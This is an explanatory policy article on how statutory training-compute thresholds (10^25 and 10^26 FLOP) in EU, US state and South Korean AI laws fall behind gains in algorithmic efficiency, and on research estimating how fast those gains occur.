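# How compute thresholds for AI models fall behind algorithmic efficiency, and how to keep them tied to risk

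## Compute thresholds and the laws that use them

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, written into law, above which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on legal duties. The European Union, South Korea and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have adopted such thresholds, and a draft bill in the US House of Representatives contains another. In each case, developers of models above the threshold have duties such as assessing risks, reporting serious incidents and, in Illinois, paying for outside audits, while developers of models below it have lighter duties or none.

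All these laws set their threshold at either 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and it stays fixed until someone with the authority changes it. But the computation needed to build a model of a given ability falls as researchers find better methods, so a model of the kind the legislature meant to cover can end up below the threshold.

### What the number counts

Compute thresholds are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. Chip speed is measured in operations per second, and the two are easy to confuse. ZwillGen's *A Window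 into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a law firm's summary, gives the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which is a measure of a computer's speed. The legal threshold is a total of 10^26 operations (a hundred million billion billion), however long they take.

Nobody tallies the operations one at a time. For a dense language model, meaning one in which every part of the network works on every piece of text, a simple rule comes close:

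training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Tokens are the words and word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations training performs per parameter for each token. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes roughly twice as many, which adds four.

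For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a little over the European threshold and about an eighth of the American one.

One can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and achieving 40% of that, perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and would finish the run in the example in about 35 days. The two estimates should roughly agree, so an outsider who knows something about the data centre can check the figure a developer reports.

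Neither method specifies which training runs to count in the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that there is no agreed standard. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training (the long first phase of training, on a large, general body of text), whereas several of the laws also count later rounds of training.

### Why legislators chose it

Compute matters to legislatures because it gives some indication of what a model will be able to do. As developers increase training compute, along with parameters and data, the model's error in predicting unseen text falls smoothly, following regularities that researchers call scaling laws. Practical abilities, such as passing an examination or writing a working program, also improve with compute, but less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close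 to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and that performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

Some researchers doubt that such jumps are real. They argue that the model improves gradually and that an all-or-nothing score hides the improvement until it is nearly complete. According to the article, though, all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since a sum is either right or wrong. The disagreement may make little difference to where the law sets a threshold, because on either view compute predicts a model's general ability fairly well and any particular ability poorly.

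Legislators mostly have no better measure that is as easy to use as compute. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities only after building it, but can estimate the compute earlier, because it chooses the size of the model and the amount of data before training begins. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) depends on this. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or has started to train, a model for which the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company can therefore know that the law covers it before training ends.

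Compute is also attractive as a measure because it is expensive. Training runs near the thresholds cost millions of dollars and usually need specialised chips, so a high threshold leaves out universities, small firms and individual researchers without the law having to name them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* emphasises this advantage and the fact that others can verify the figure afterwards. But it recommends using the threshold only as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny, with some way of updating the number.

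### What better methods do to a fixed number

Thresholds need updating mainly because of gains in algorithmic efficiency, which is the amount of capability a method gets from a given amount of training compute. Suppose the best method available this year needs 10^26 FLOP to produce a model that can break into a company's network unaided. Next year a research group cleans up the training data, changes the model's architecture, and gets the same ability with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a fourfold gain in efficiency. A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover the first model but not the second, although both can do the same harm.

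Gains in algorithmic efficiency are large enough to matter while a law is in force. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites one estimate that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months. A developer can also obtain much of a large model's ability at a fraction of the cost by training a small model on the large one's outputs, a technique called distillation. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) adds that newer "reasoning" models use much of their computation to answer each query, which a count of training compute doesn't include.

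The largest training runs are also growing, so more models cross any fixed threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports research finding that the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. In 2017, only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP; by the time of the article, more than 200 had. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, that about 30 notable models will have crossed the current American threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the end of the decade.

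A fixed threshold can therefore cover a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional while also missing models trained with less compute that have caught up with the abilities the legislature worried about. California's legislators seem to have anticipated the second problem. In the opening findings of Senate Bill 53, they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

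### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Both numbers mark a position relative to the leading models of 2023, but neither began as a measurement of danger. The Center for Data Innovation writes that the current definitions have "no strong technical basis", which is fair if a technical basis means a known link between an amount of compute and a specific harm.

The higher threshold came first, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which set 10^26 operations as the level at which developers would have to report to the federal government. No released model had reached that level, so the order applied to the next generation of models rather than those already on the market. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* puts 10^26 at roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The order set a separate threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models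 trained mainly on biological sequence data, because specialised scientific models need far less computation than general ones.

President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, but legislators kept using its threshold of 10^26. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, had already used the figure, and after the governor vetoed it, its successor, SB 53, kept the same threshold. New York and Illinois followed California. The South Korean government also considered the American standard when it chose 10^26.

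By then, models had passed the 10^26 threshold, which no existing model had reached in 2023. According to the Center for Data Innovation, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, about sixteen months after the executive order. All the statutes that use 10^26 date from after the order was drafted.

The European Union set its threshold at the level of the most advanced existing models rather than above it. In its published questions and answers on the AI Act, the European Commission explains that 10^25 is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced capabilities recorded so far, and estimates that training such a model costs tens of millions. The threshold covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra from the start. The tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds thus seems to reflect a choice about whether to include existing models more than a disagreement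 about how much risk to accept.

### The laws as they stand

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act concerns general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated to July 2026, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

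California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It bases developers' duties on both training compute and revenue. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents. Only the "large" developers among them, whose revenue together with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

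New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has nearly the same text as California's law. The act, which Governor Kathy Hochul first signed in December 2025, originally set a $100 million floor for the cost of compute and covered distilled models. The version she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as closely tracking the Californian act. The amending bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California (New York State Senate, 2026).

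Illinois also adopted the definition. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), and the act takes effect in January 2027. Unlike the two laws it is modeled on, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

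South Korea's AI Basic Act and the enforcement decree that fills in its details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) cites the science ministry's formal notice of the decree for the compute threshold of 10^26. A system must meet other criteria as well as the compute threshold, including that it represents the state of the art, as ZwillGen explains.

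The last entry in the table, the Great American AI Act, is only a discussion draft, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. It would impose transparency duties similar to California's and require regular audits by licensed verifiers. It would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* judged its prospects poor, with House Democrats opposed and the Republican leadership reportedly sceptical.

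| Law | Training compute (FLOP) | What crossing the line triggers | Who may change the number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | European Commission, by delegated act | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, also a published risk framework | Legislature; a state department recommends changes yearly from 2027 | California Legislature |
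| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | As in California, with faster incident reports and a filed disclosure statement for large developers | Legislature; a state office may recommend changes yearly from 2028, with no express power over the number | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | As in New York, plus yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 | The number is in the statute; a state agency may recommend changes yearly from 2029 | Illinois General Assembly |
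| South Korea, enforcement decree | At least 10^26, with further criteria | Risk-management plan and user protection measures | The government, by amending the decree | Cooley |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 10^26 | Transparency duties and audits | Unsettled while the bill is a draft | Center for Data Innovation; Transformer |

The European Commission can classify a model as carrying systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if its training compute falls short of 10^25 FLOP. The three American states define a frontier model partly by its training compute, so a model below their threshold doesn't qualify, whatever its developer's revenue. For example, a company with billions in sales may already be subject to California's SB 53 because of its largest model, but it doesn't have to produce a transparency report for a second model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, however capable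 that model is. If the second model causes what would otherwise count as a critical safety incident, the California Legislature has "encouraged, but not required" the company to report it.

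## Deciding what the boundary is meant to follow

Before choosing a number, a legislature has to decide which models the threshold should keep covering as methods improve. It may want to cover every model that can do a particular kind of harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Or it may want to cover the most advanced models of the day, usually called the frontier, whatever they can do. When a law is new, both aims can lead to the same number, because a dangerous ability will probably appear first in the largest models. Over time, the first aim requires lowering the number and the second requires raising it.

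### Fixed danger or the frontier

If the threshold is meant to follow a fixed level of danger, it has to fall, because developers need less compute each year to reach that level. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that governments must lower the threshold once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes thresholds for pausing AI development, suggests that regulators could adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best.

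If the threshold is meant to cover only frontier models, it has to rise as developers use more compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 FLOP as a threshold intended to rise over time so that it affects only a few systems. One reason to keep the number small is the regulator's workload. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number added growing each year. An office with the staff to examine a dozen models couldn't examine all of those, and many of them would by then be well behind the leaders.

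To see how quickly the two aims separate, suppose that a law starts at 10^26 FLOP, that better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability threefold each year, and that the largest training runs grow fivefold each year. After n years:

threshold for a fixed danger = 10^26 ÷ 3^n

threshold at the frontier = 10^26 × 5^n

| Years after enactment | Fixed danger (FLOP) | Frontier (FLOP) | Ratio |
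|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 15 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 225 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 3,375 |

After three years, the two numbers differ by a factor of about 3,400. If a legislature kept the threshold at 10^26, it would by then be 27 times too high to catch the original danger and 125 times too low to single out the frontier. With slower rates, the two numbers would still diverge, but more gradually.

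The ratio also shows how capable a model could be and still stay below a threshold at the frontier. In the third year, a developer could train a model with just under 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP without crossing it. Because methods have improved 27-fold, that model would be roughly as capable as one trained with 3.4 × 10^29 FLOP at the start, assuming the gains hold at that scale. A model could therefore far exceed the ability that first worried the legislature and still fall outside the law because other models had advanced further.

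### Reasons to move the number either way

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest account of what should move a threshold. Its first consideration is new knowledge about risk. Regulators cover the largest models because those models might be dangerous, and if testing shows that some of them pose little risk, regulators can raise the threshold.

Efficiency gains can be a reason to either lower or raise a compute threshold. Lowering it at the pace of the gains would keep it at the same level of capability. But more developers can afford training runs above the lower threshold, so start-ups and universities would come under duties that the legislature designed for the largest companies, and the regulator would have many more developers to supervise.

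Cheaper chips change who can afford to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, but not what that model can do. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the computation available per dollar on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. They put the compute cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at about $70 million in 2024. At the rate they cite, the same run would cost about $26 million three years later, and if methods also improved threefold a year, the same capability would cost about $1 million. Regulators could raise the threshold to spare the smaller companies that can now reach it, but Heim and Koessler point out that this would mean accepting more risk. They also criticise the EU AI Act for listing "increased hardware efficiency" alongside better algorithms as a ground for changing its threshold, which they suspect comes from confusing the two effects.

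The remaining considerations concern the world around the model. One is the balance of attack and defence. A model that finds flaws in software helps both intruders and the people who repair the flaws, and if defenders gain more, the ability becomes less dangerous. Another is how many people want to use AI for harm and have the means to do it. The last is society's adaptation, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines as reducing the harm expected from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. For example, if companies that make DNA to order screened every request for dangerous sequences, a model that could design a pathogen would be less useful to a terrorist.

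Heim and Koessler conclude that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. In the three-year example, suppose defences had improved so much that a model needed ten times the original effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) to pose the original level of risk. The threshold would then need to fall to 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP rather than 3.7 × 10^24. Their conclusion seems right as long as the world is getting better at coping with AI. But if AI turned out to favour attackers, or more people set out to misuse it, a weaker model could do the same damage as before, and the threshold would have to fall faster than efficiency alone implies. There are published estimates of efficiency gains, but Heim and Koessler offer no comparable figure for defence or adaptation, so it is hard to say in advance how much of the fall these would cancel.

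### Early users and late ones

The best argument for following the frontier is that the first developers to reach a dangerous capability matter most. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set it out with a simple model. The performance p that a developer gets from spending i dollars on compute is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations, and so reflects the price of chips, and f_a converts operations into performance, and so reflects the quality of the algorithms. Both improve over time. As a result, a given performance gets cheaper, which Pilz and his co-authors call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

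The access effect can be large. Training a program to classify the images in a standard test set with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the performance effect helps the largest spenders too, so they usually stay ahead. If a large company, a medium-sized firm and an individual each keep a constant budget while efficiency improves, the large company will be the first to train a model with some new capability. The firm will do so later, and the individual later still, but by then the company will have trained a better model. In practice, the largest companies have also been raising their budgets faster than everyone else, which extends their lead.

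On this view, a regulator who watches the frontier will see each dangerous capability when it first appears, while only a few companies have it. Governments can use the time before it spreads to repair vulnerable software, tighten controls on laboratory supplies or prepare other defences. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and argues for making the most of it instead of trying to stop the spread.

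The objection is that a dangerous capability stays dangerous when it becomes cheap. Most people who want to build a weapon could never have paid for a frontier training run, so the danger from them begins when the price falls. Pilz and colleagues accept much of this. They claim only that oversight of the largest spenders addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", and they give several reasons why those spenders' lead might not protect anyone. Some fields may favour attack so heavily that a better model is little help to defenders. For example, a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The lead also shrinks in areas where performance approaches a ceiling, and it ends at once if a company publishes its model's parameters or has them stolen.

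How long the interval lasts depends largely on the rate of efficiency gains, which *The Closing Window* puts anywhere from threefold to sixtyfold a year, citing other estimates. At sixtyfold, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP would need about 5 × 10^20 after three years. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs that many operations in about two and a half weeks at full speed. The highest estimate can't be extrapolated that far with any confidence, but it shows where the fixed-danger approach eventually fails. A legislature can keep lowering the threshold, but a regulator can't supervise everyone who owns a computer. According to *The Closing Window*, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

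A legislature could follow each target in turn. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in 2024 after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, proposed setting a threshold between the compute of GPT-4 and the expected compute of GPT-5. The regulator would test every model above the threshold and raise it again if the tests found nothing dangerous. This would be a sensible way to search for danger with limited staff. But once a test finds a dangerous capability, the reason for raising the threshold disappears. The regulator then knows an amount of compute that is enough to produce that capability, and the amount needed will fall as methods improve. The article deals only with the first appearance of such capabilities and leaves open whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long term.

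### What the European definition follows

The EU AI Act comes close to explicitly tying its threshold to the frontier. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have "high impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities at least equal to the best found in the leading general-purpose models. The definition mentions no particular harm or date. Heim and Koessler infer that it refers to whichever models are most advanced at any given time, because a legislature that meant the leading models of 2024 would have said so for legal certainty. On their reading, the European Commission would have to keep moving the threshold with the frontier. Article 51(3) supports this reading, since it requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art".

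The same paragraph lists algorithmic improvements among the reasons for an amendment. This makes sense even in a law that follows the frontier, because a company trying to catch up could use newer methods to match the leading model with less compute than its developer used. A threshold set exactly at the leader's compute would miss that company. If methods improved threefold a year and the leading model were a year old, the threshold would have to be about a third of the leader's compute. Efficiency gains would therefore keep the threshold somewhat below the largest run's compute, but it would still rise as the largest runs grew.

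This definition also affects how a provider can rebut the presumption under Article 52(2). Heim and Koessler welcome the rebuttal as a correction for an imprecise measure. But if high-impact capabilities mean those of the current leaders, a provider might succeed only because its rivals had overtaken it. A model that could help someone attack a power grid in one year could do so just as well two years later, when it no longer matched the best models. The Commission's separate power to designate models may not close this gap, since the Act measures equivalence against the same high-impact capabilities. Heim and Koessler also find the Act's wording on equivalence unclear.

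### Starting scrutiny or deciding the duties

A legislature must also decide what happens when a model crosses the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that subjects those above some value to more regulatory scrutiny than those below it. That scrutiny can be limited to registering, reporting on and testing the model, with any restrictions depending on the test results. But a law can also restrict training based on compute alone, by forbidding runs above a certain size or requiring a permit for them.

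*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce international AI agreements, compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. All four would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of them also set a lower threshold, above which a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a United States bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, that would have required registration and benchmark tests for models trained with less compute, and a safety plan and a permit for those trained with more.

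The choice determines how serious a mistake is. A developer whose harmless model crosses a registration threshold has to fill in a form, but if the threshold triggers a ban, nobody can use the model. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) therefore defends compute thresholds for duties such as registration, where it sees little downside, but asks for careful cost-benefit analysis and adaptable criteria before a government restricts how developers may deploy their models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute should not define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead.

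### Hooker's critique and the first-filter reply

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) rejects fixed thresholds even for sorting models into tiers. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for any hard-coded number to work. Much of her evidence comes from small models that beat large ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the best daily scores for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

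Hooker's second argument is that scaling laws don't justify a particular threshold. A legislature would need to know at what amount of compute a dangerous ability appears, but scaling laws describe a model's error, not its practical abilities. Some tasks, such as writing code, have improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while others have been erratic. Hooker notes that none of the policies included a reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. She also cites the American executive order's lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models, which a model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded sixfold without appearing decidedly riskier than its predecessors.

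The comparisons of small and large models are good evidence that a fixed threshold loses its meaning as methods improve. They are weaker evidence that compute fails to pick out the most capable models at any one time, because they are based on parameter counts, and a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a larger one. The models also come from different years and developers. Transformer observed in 2024 that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

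Heim and Koessler answer Hooker by arguing that compute can still serve as a first filter if it is used only to select models for closer examination. They accept that it is a "very crude proxy", since compute predicts a model's error, error predicts its abilities and abilities predict its risk, and each of these links is imperfect. The EU's Digital Services Act also uses a crude measure as a first filter. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, though a count of users doesn't directly measure harm. Transformer adds that without some filter, a government that wanted to judge models by their abilities would have to require expensive tests of every new one, which large companies could afford but start-ups could not.

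Heim and Koessler think the AI Act mostly fits this description, although it requires providers above the threshold to reduce systemic risks as well as look for them. They suggest that the Act's codes of practice should base the particular measures on test results. They would allow a few precautions, such as protecting a model against theft, to start at the threshold, provided that a developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. They would also base duties on compute where the threshold is high enough to affect only a handful of rich companies.

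The two sides agree on more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Hooker grants that operation counts allow comparison across different hardware, and that cloud providers could perhaps infer them. She would keep compute as one part of an index of risk and direct scrutiny at roughly the top 5 to 10% of models each year. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers from Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker headed, also recommends thresholds that change over time. But a percentile threshold also follows the frontier. Even with a better index than compute alone, a dangerous model would drop out of the top 10% once enough other models scored higher.

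The first-filter reply deals much better with harmless models above the threshold, which testing can clear, than with dangerous models below it, which can go untested. Efficiency gains steadily produce more of these dangerous models. Newer ways of improving models may have widened the gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that can go wrong, because later training and the compute a model uses when it runs now matter more than they did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Hooker's objection and notes that fine-tuning, a later round of training on specialised data, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training.

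A legislature can reduce this problem by setting the threshold lower, which is easier to justify when the requirements it triggers are light. Heim and Koessler hold that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. In the three-year example, a government following this principle could require registration from about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, where models might now pose the original danger, and reserve expensive audits for models near the frontier. The American state laws each have a single compute threshold, so they lack a lower tier for models that pose the original danger with less compute.

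## Measuring how fast the compute needed for a capability falls

The three-year example assumed that better methods cut the compute needed for a capability threefold each year. If the true rate were tenfold, a threshold that began at 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^23 FLOP in three years, rather than to 3.7 × 10^24, to correspond to the same level of danger. Published estimates of the rate range from under twofold to about sixtyfold a year.

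To estimate the rate, researchers need the training compute, capability and release date of many models. Companies often keep the compute secret. Capability is hard to compare over time because models soon answer nearly every question on a benchmark, and researchers move on to harder benchmarks. Developers have also increased their compute and improved their methods in the same years, so researchers struggle to tell how much of a newer model's ability comes from each.

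### Adding the date to a scaling law

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law published in 2022, which predicts a model's error L from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. Ho and his co-authors then assumed that better methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has, by an amount that grows each year:

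effective N = N × e^(g × years)

effective D = D × e^(h × years)

Fitting this version to models from different dates gives values for g and h. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the compute needed for a given error falls by a factor of e^(g + h) each year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given capability halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold fall each year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), which most people round to threefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives the rate as roughly two- to sixfold a year.

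The estimate's main weakness is its assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Some have much better methods than others, and if those developers also train the largest models, the fit mixes the effect of methods with the effect of compute. Parker Whitfill raised this objection, and Ho responds to it in Epoch AI's review of the literature, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He concedes that progress might be as much as nine times slower than he had estimated, and reports that updated data widen the confidence interval to between 1.5- and 64-fold. The estimate also covers only pre-training and ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

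### Putting every model on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to compare models that never took the same test. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumed that

score = σ(a × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, and a describes how widely the difficulty of the benchmark's questions varies. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Some models have taken both older and newer tests, which ties all of the tests to one scale. With 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, the fit gives 1.60 for the GPT-4 of March 2023 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

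The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute raises capability, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k separately from b, Ho and colleagues used families of models that one developer had trained in several sizes by the same recipe. Three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, and they gave an average k of 0.168. Ho and colleagues then calculated b for every other model. Among models that were at the frontier when they came out, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get a year's improvement from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, times as much compute. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year.

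The range around that figure is 1- to 50-fold, mostly because k is so uncertain. The three families contain only twelve models. The first two give central rates of five- and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the researchers could not explain the difference. When they tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, the central rate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3- to 40-fold. They assumed that methods improve at the same rate at 10^21 FLOP as at 10^25, because they had too little data to test this.

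### How quickly others catch up

Neither estimate directly measures how soon someone else can reproduce a dangerous capability with less compute, which is what matters for a threshold. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) measured this catch-up progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He distinguishes it from frontier progress, which is the improvement that better methods would bring to the best models for a given growth in compute. Frontier progress is harder to observe because measuring it requires estimating how a far larger model trained with old methods would have performed.

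Scher used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For a given score, such as 30, he listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. He plotted the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the rate of catch-up. He repeated this for scores at five-point intervals, using models from 2023 to 2025.

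At scores of 30, 35 and 40, the compute needed fell 17-, 26- and 17-fold a year. The median over all scores was 16-fold, so the compute halved every 2.9 months. Scher also calculated an average that gave more weight to the lines he judged most reliable. It came to 57-fold, rounded to "60×" in his title. Taking other evidence into account, he expected the compute needed to fall about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

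Most of the lines are based on only three to eight models, so one unusual model can greatly change the slope. The line for a score of 45 implies that the compute needed falls almost 30,000-fold a year. It begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less. Scher acknowledges that nobody discovered methods ten times more efficient in that week. Errors in the compute estimates also push the rate up, because the method always picks the model with the lowest estimate. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of 200-fold a year, partly because the entries for two models were wrong.

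In the comments on the post, a critic argued that the result was due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, which is a good reason to prefer the median. The critic withdrew that objection but still argued that the method overstates progress, because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests. Even so, he thought threefold was too low for catch-up progress.

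Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took around a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on the benchmarks. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about fortyfold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it produces much more text and costs more to run on the same tests. Before the final stages of training, the two models were about equally capable.

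As of September 2025, the least compute used by any model that scored 65 on the index was 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later this minimum would be about 1.9 × 10^23, a twentyfold fall, and the critic predicted 3 × 10^23, a thirteenfold fall. A fair test of these predictions would require scoring newer models on the 2025 version of the index, because Scher expected the index's mix of tests to change.

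Ho and his co-authors had made nearly the same calculation in an appendix to their 2025 paper. They found a median of about tenfold, with results from 2- to 400-fold, and considered the method too unreliable for their main estimate. Scher replied, fairly, that their main estimate depends on twelve Llama models. Neither calculation can establish a particular rate, but they make threefold look low for catch-up since 2023, because both medians, and the forecasts of Scher and his critic, are at tenfold or above.

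### Testing innovations one at a time

Controlled experiments can separate the effects of methods and compute because the researchers choose both. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started with a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. They replaced its newer components with older ones, such as an earlier way of representing word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error on unseen text.

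Most of the individual improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, including the transformer design itself, they gave a 7.9-fold gain over a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so combining results from separate papers this way can exaggerate progress.

The team hadn't tested better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or "mixture-of-experts" designs, in which only part of the network processes each token. Adding published estimates for these brings the total gain to about 76-fold. The 2024 scaling-law study implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which is about 290 times as large.

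Patel and Han (2026) ran a larger experiment that did include data, published in September as *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They judged the results by ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by error.

The compute needed fell 1.57-fold a year, with an interval of 1.49 to 1.65. Over the six years, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain and better recipes for 3.7-fold. The annual rate compounds to about 15-fold, less than the 44-fold from multiplying the two gains, because they overlapped, as in Gundlach's experiment. Patel and Han warn that their result depends on which recipe and collection they chose for each year. They also didn't test text generated by other models or any training after pre-training.

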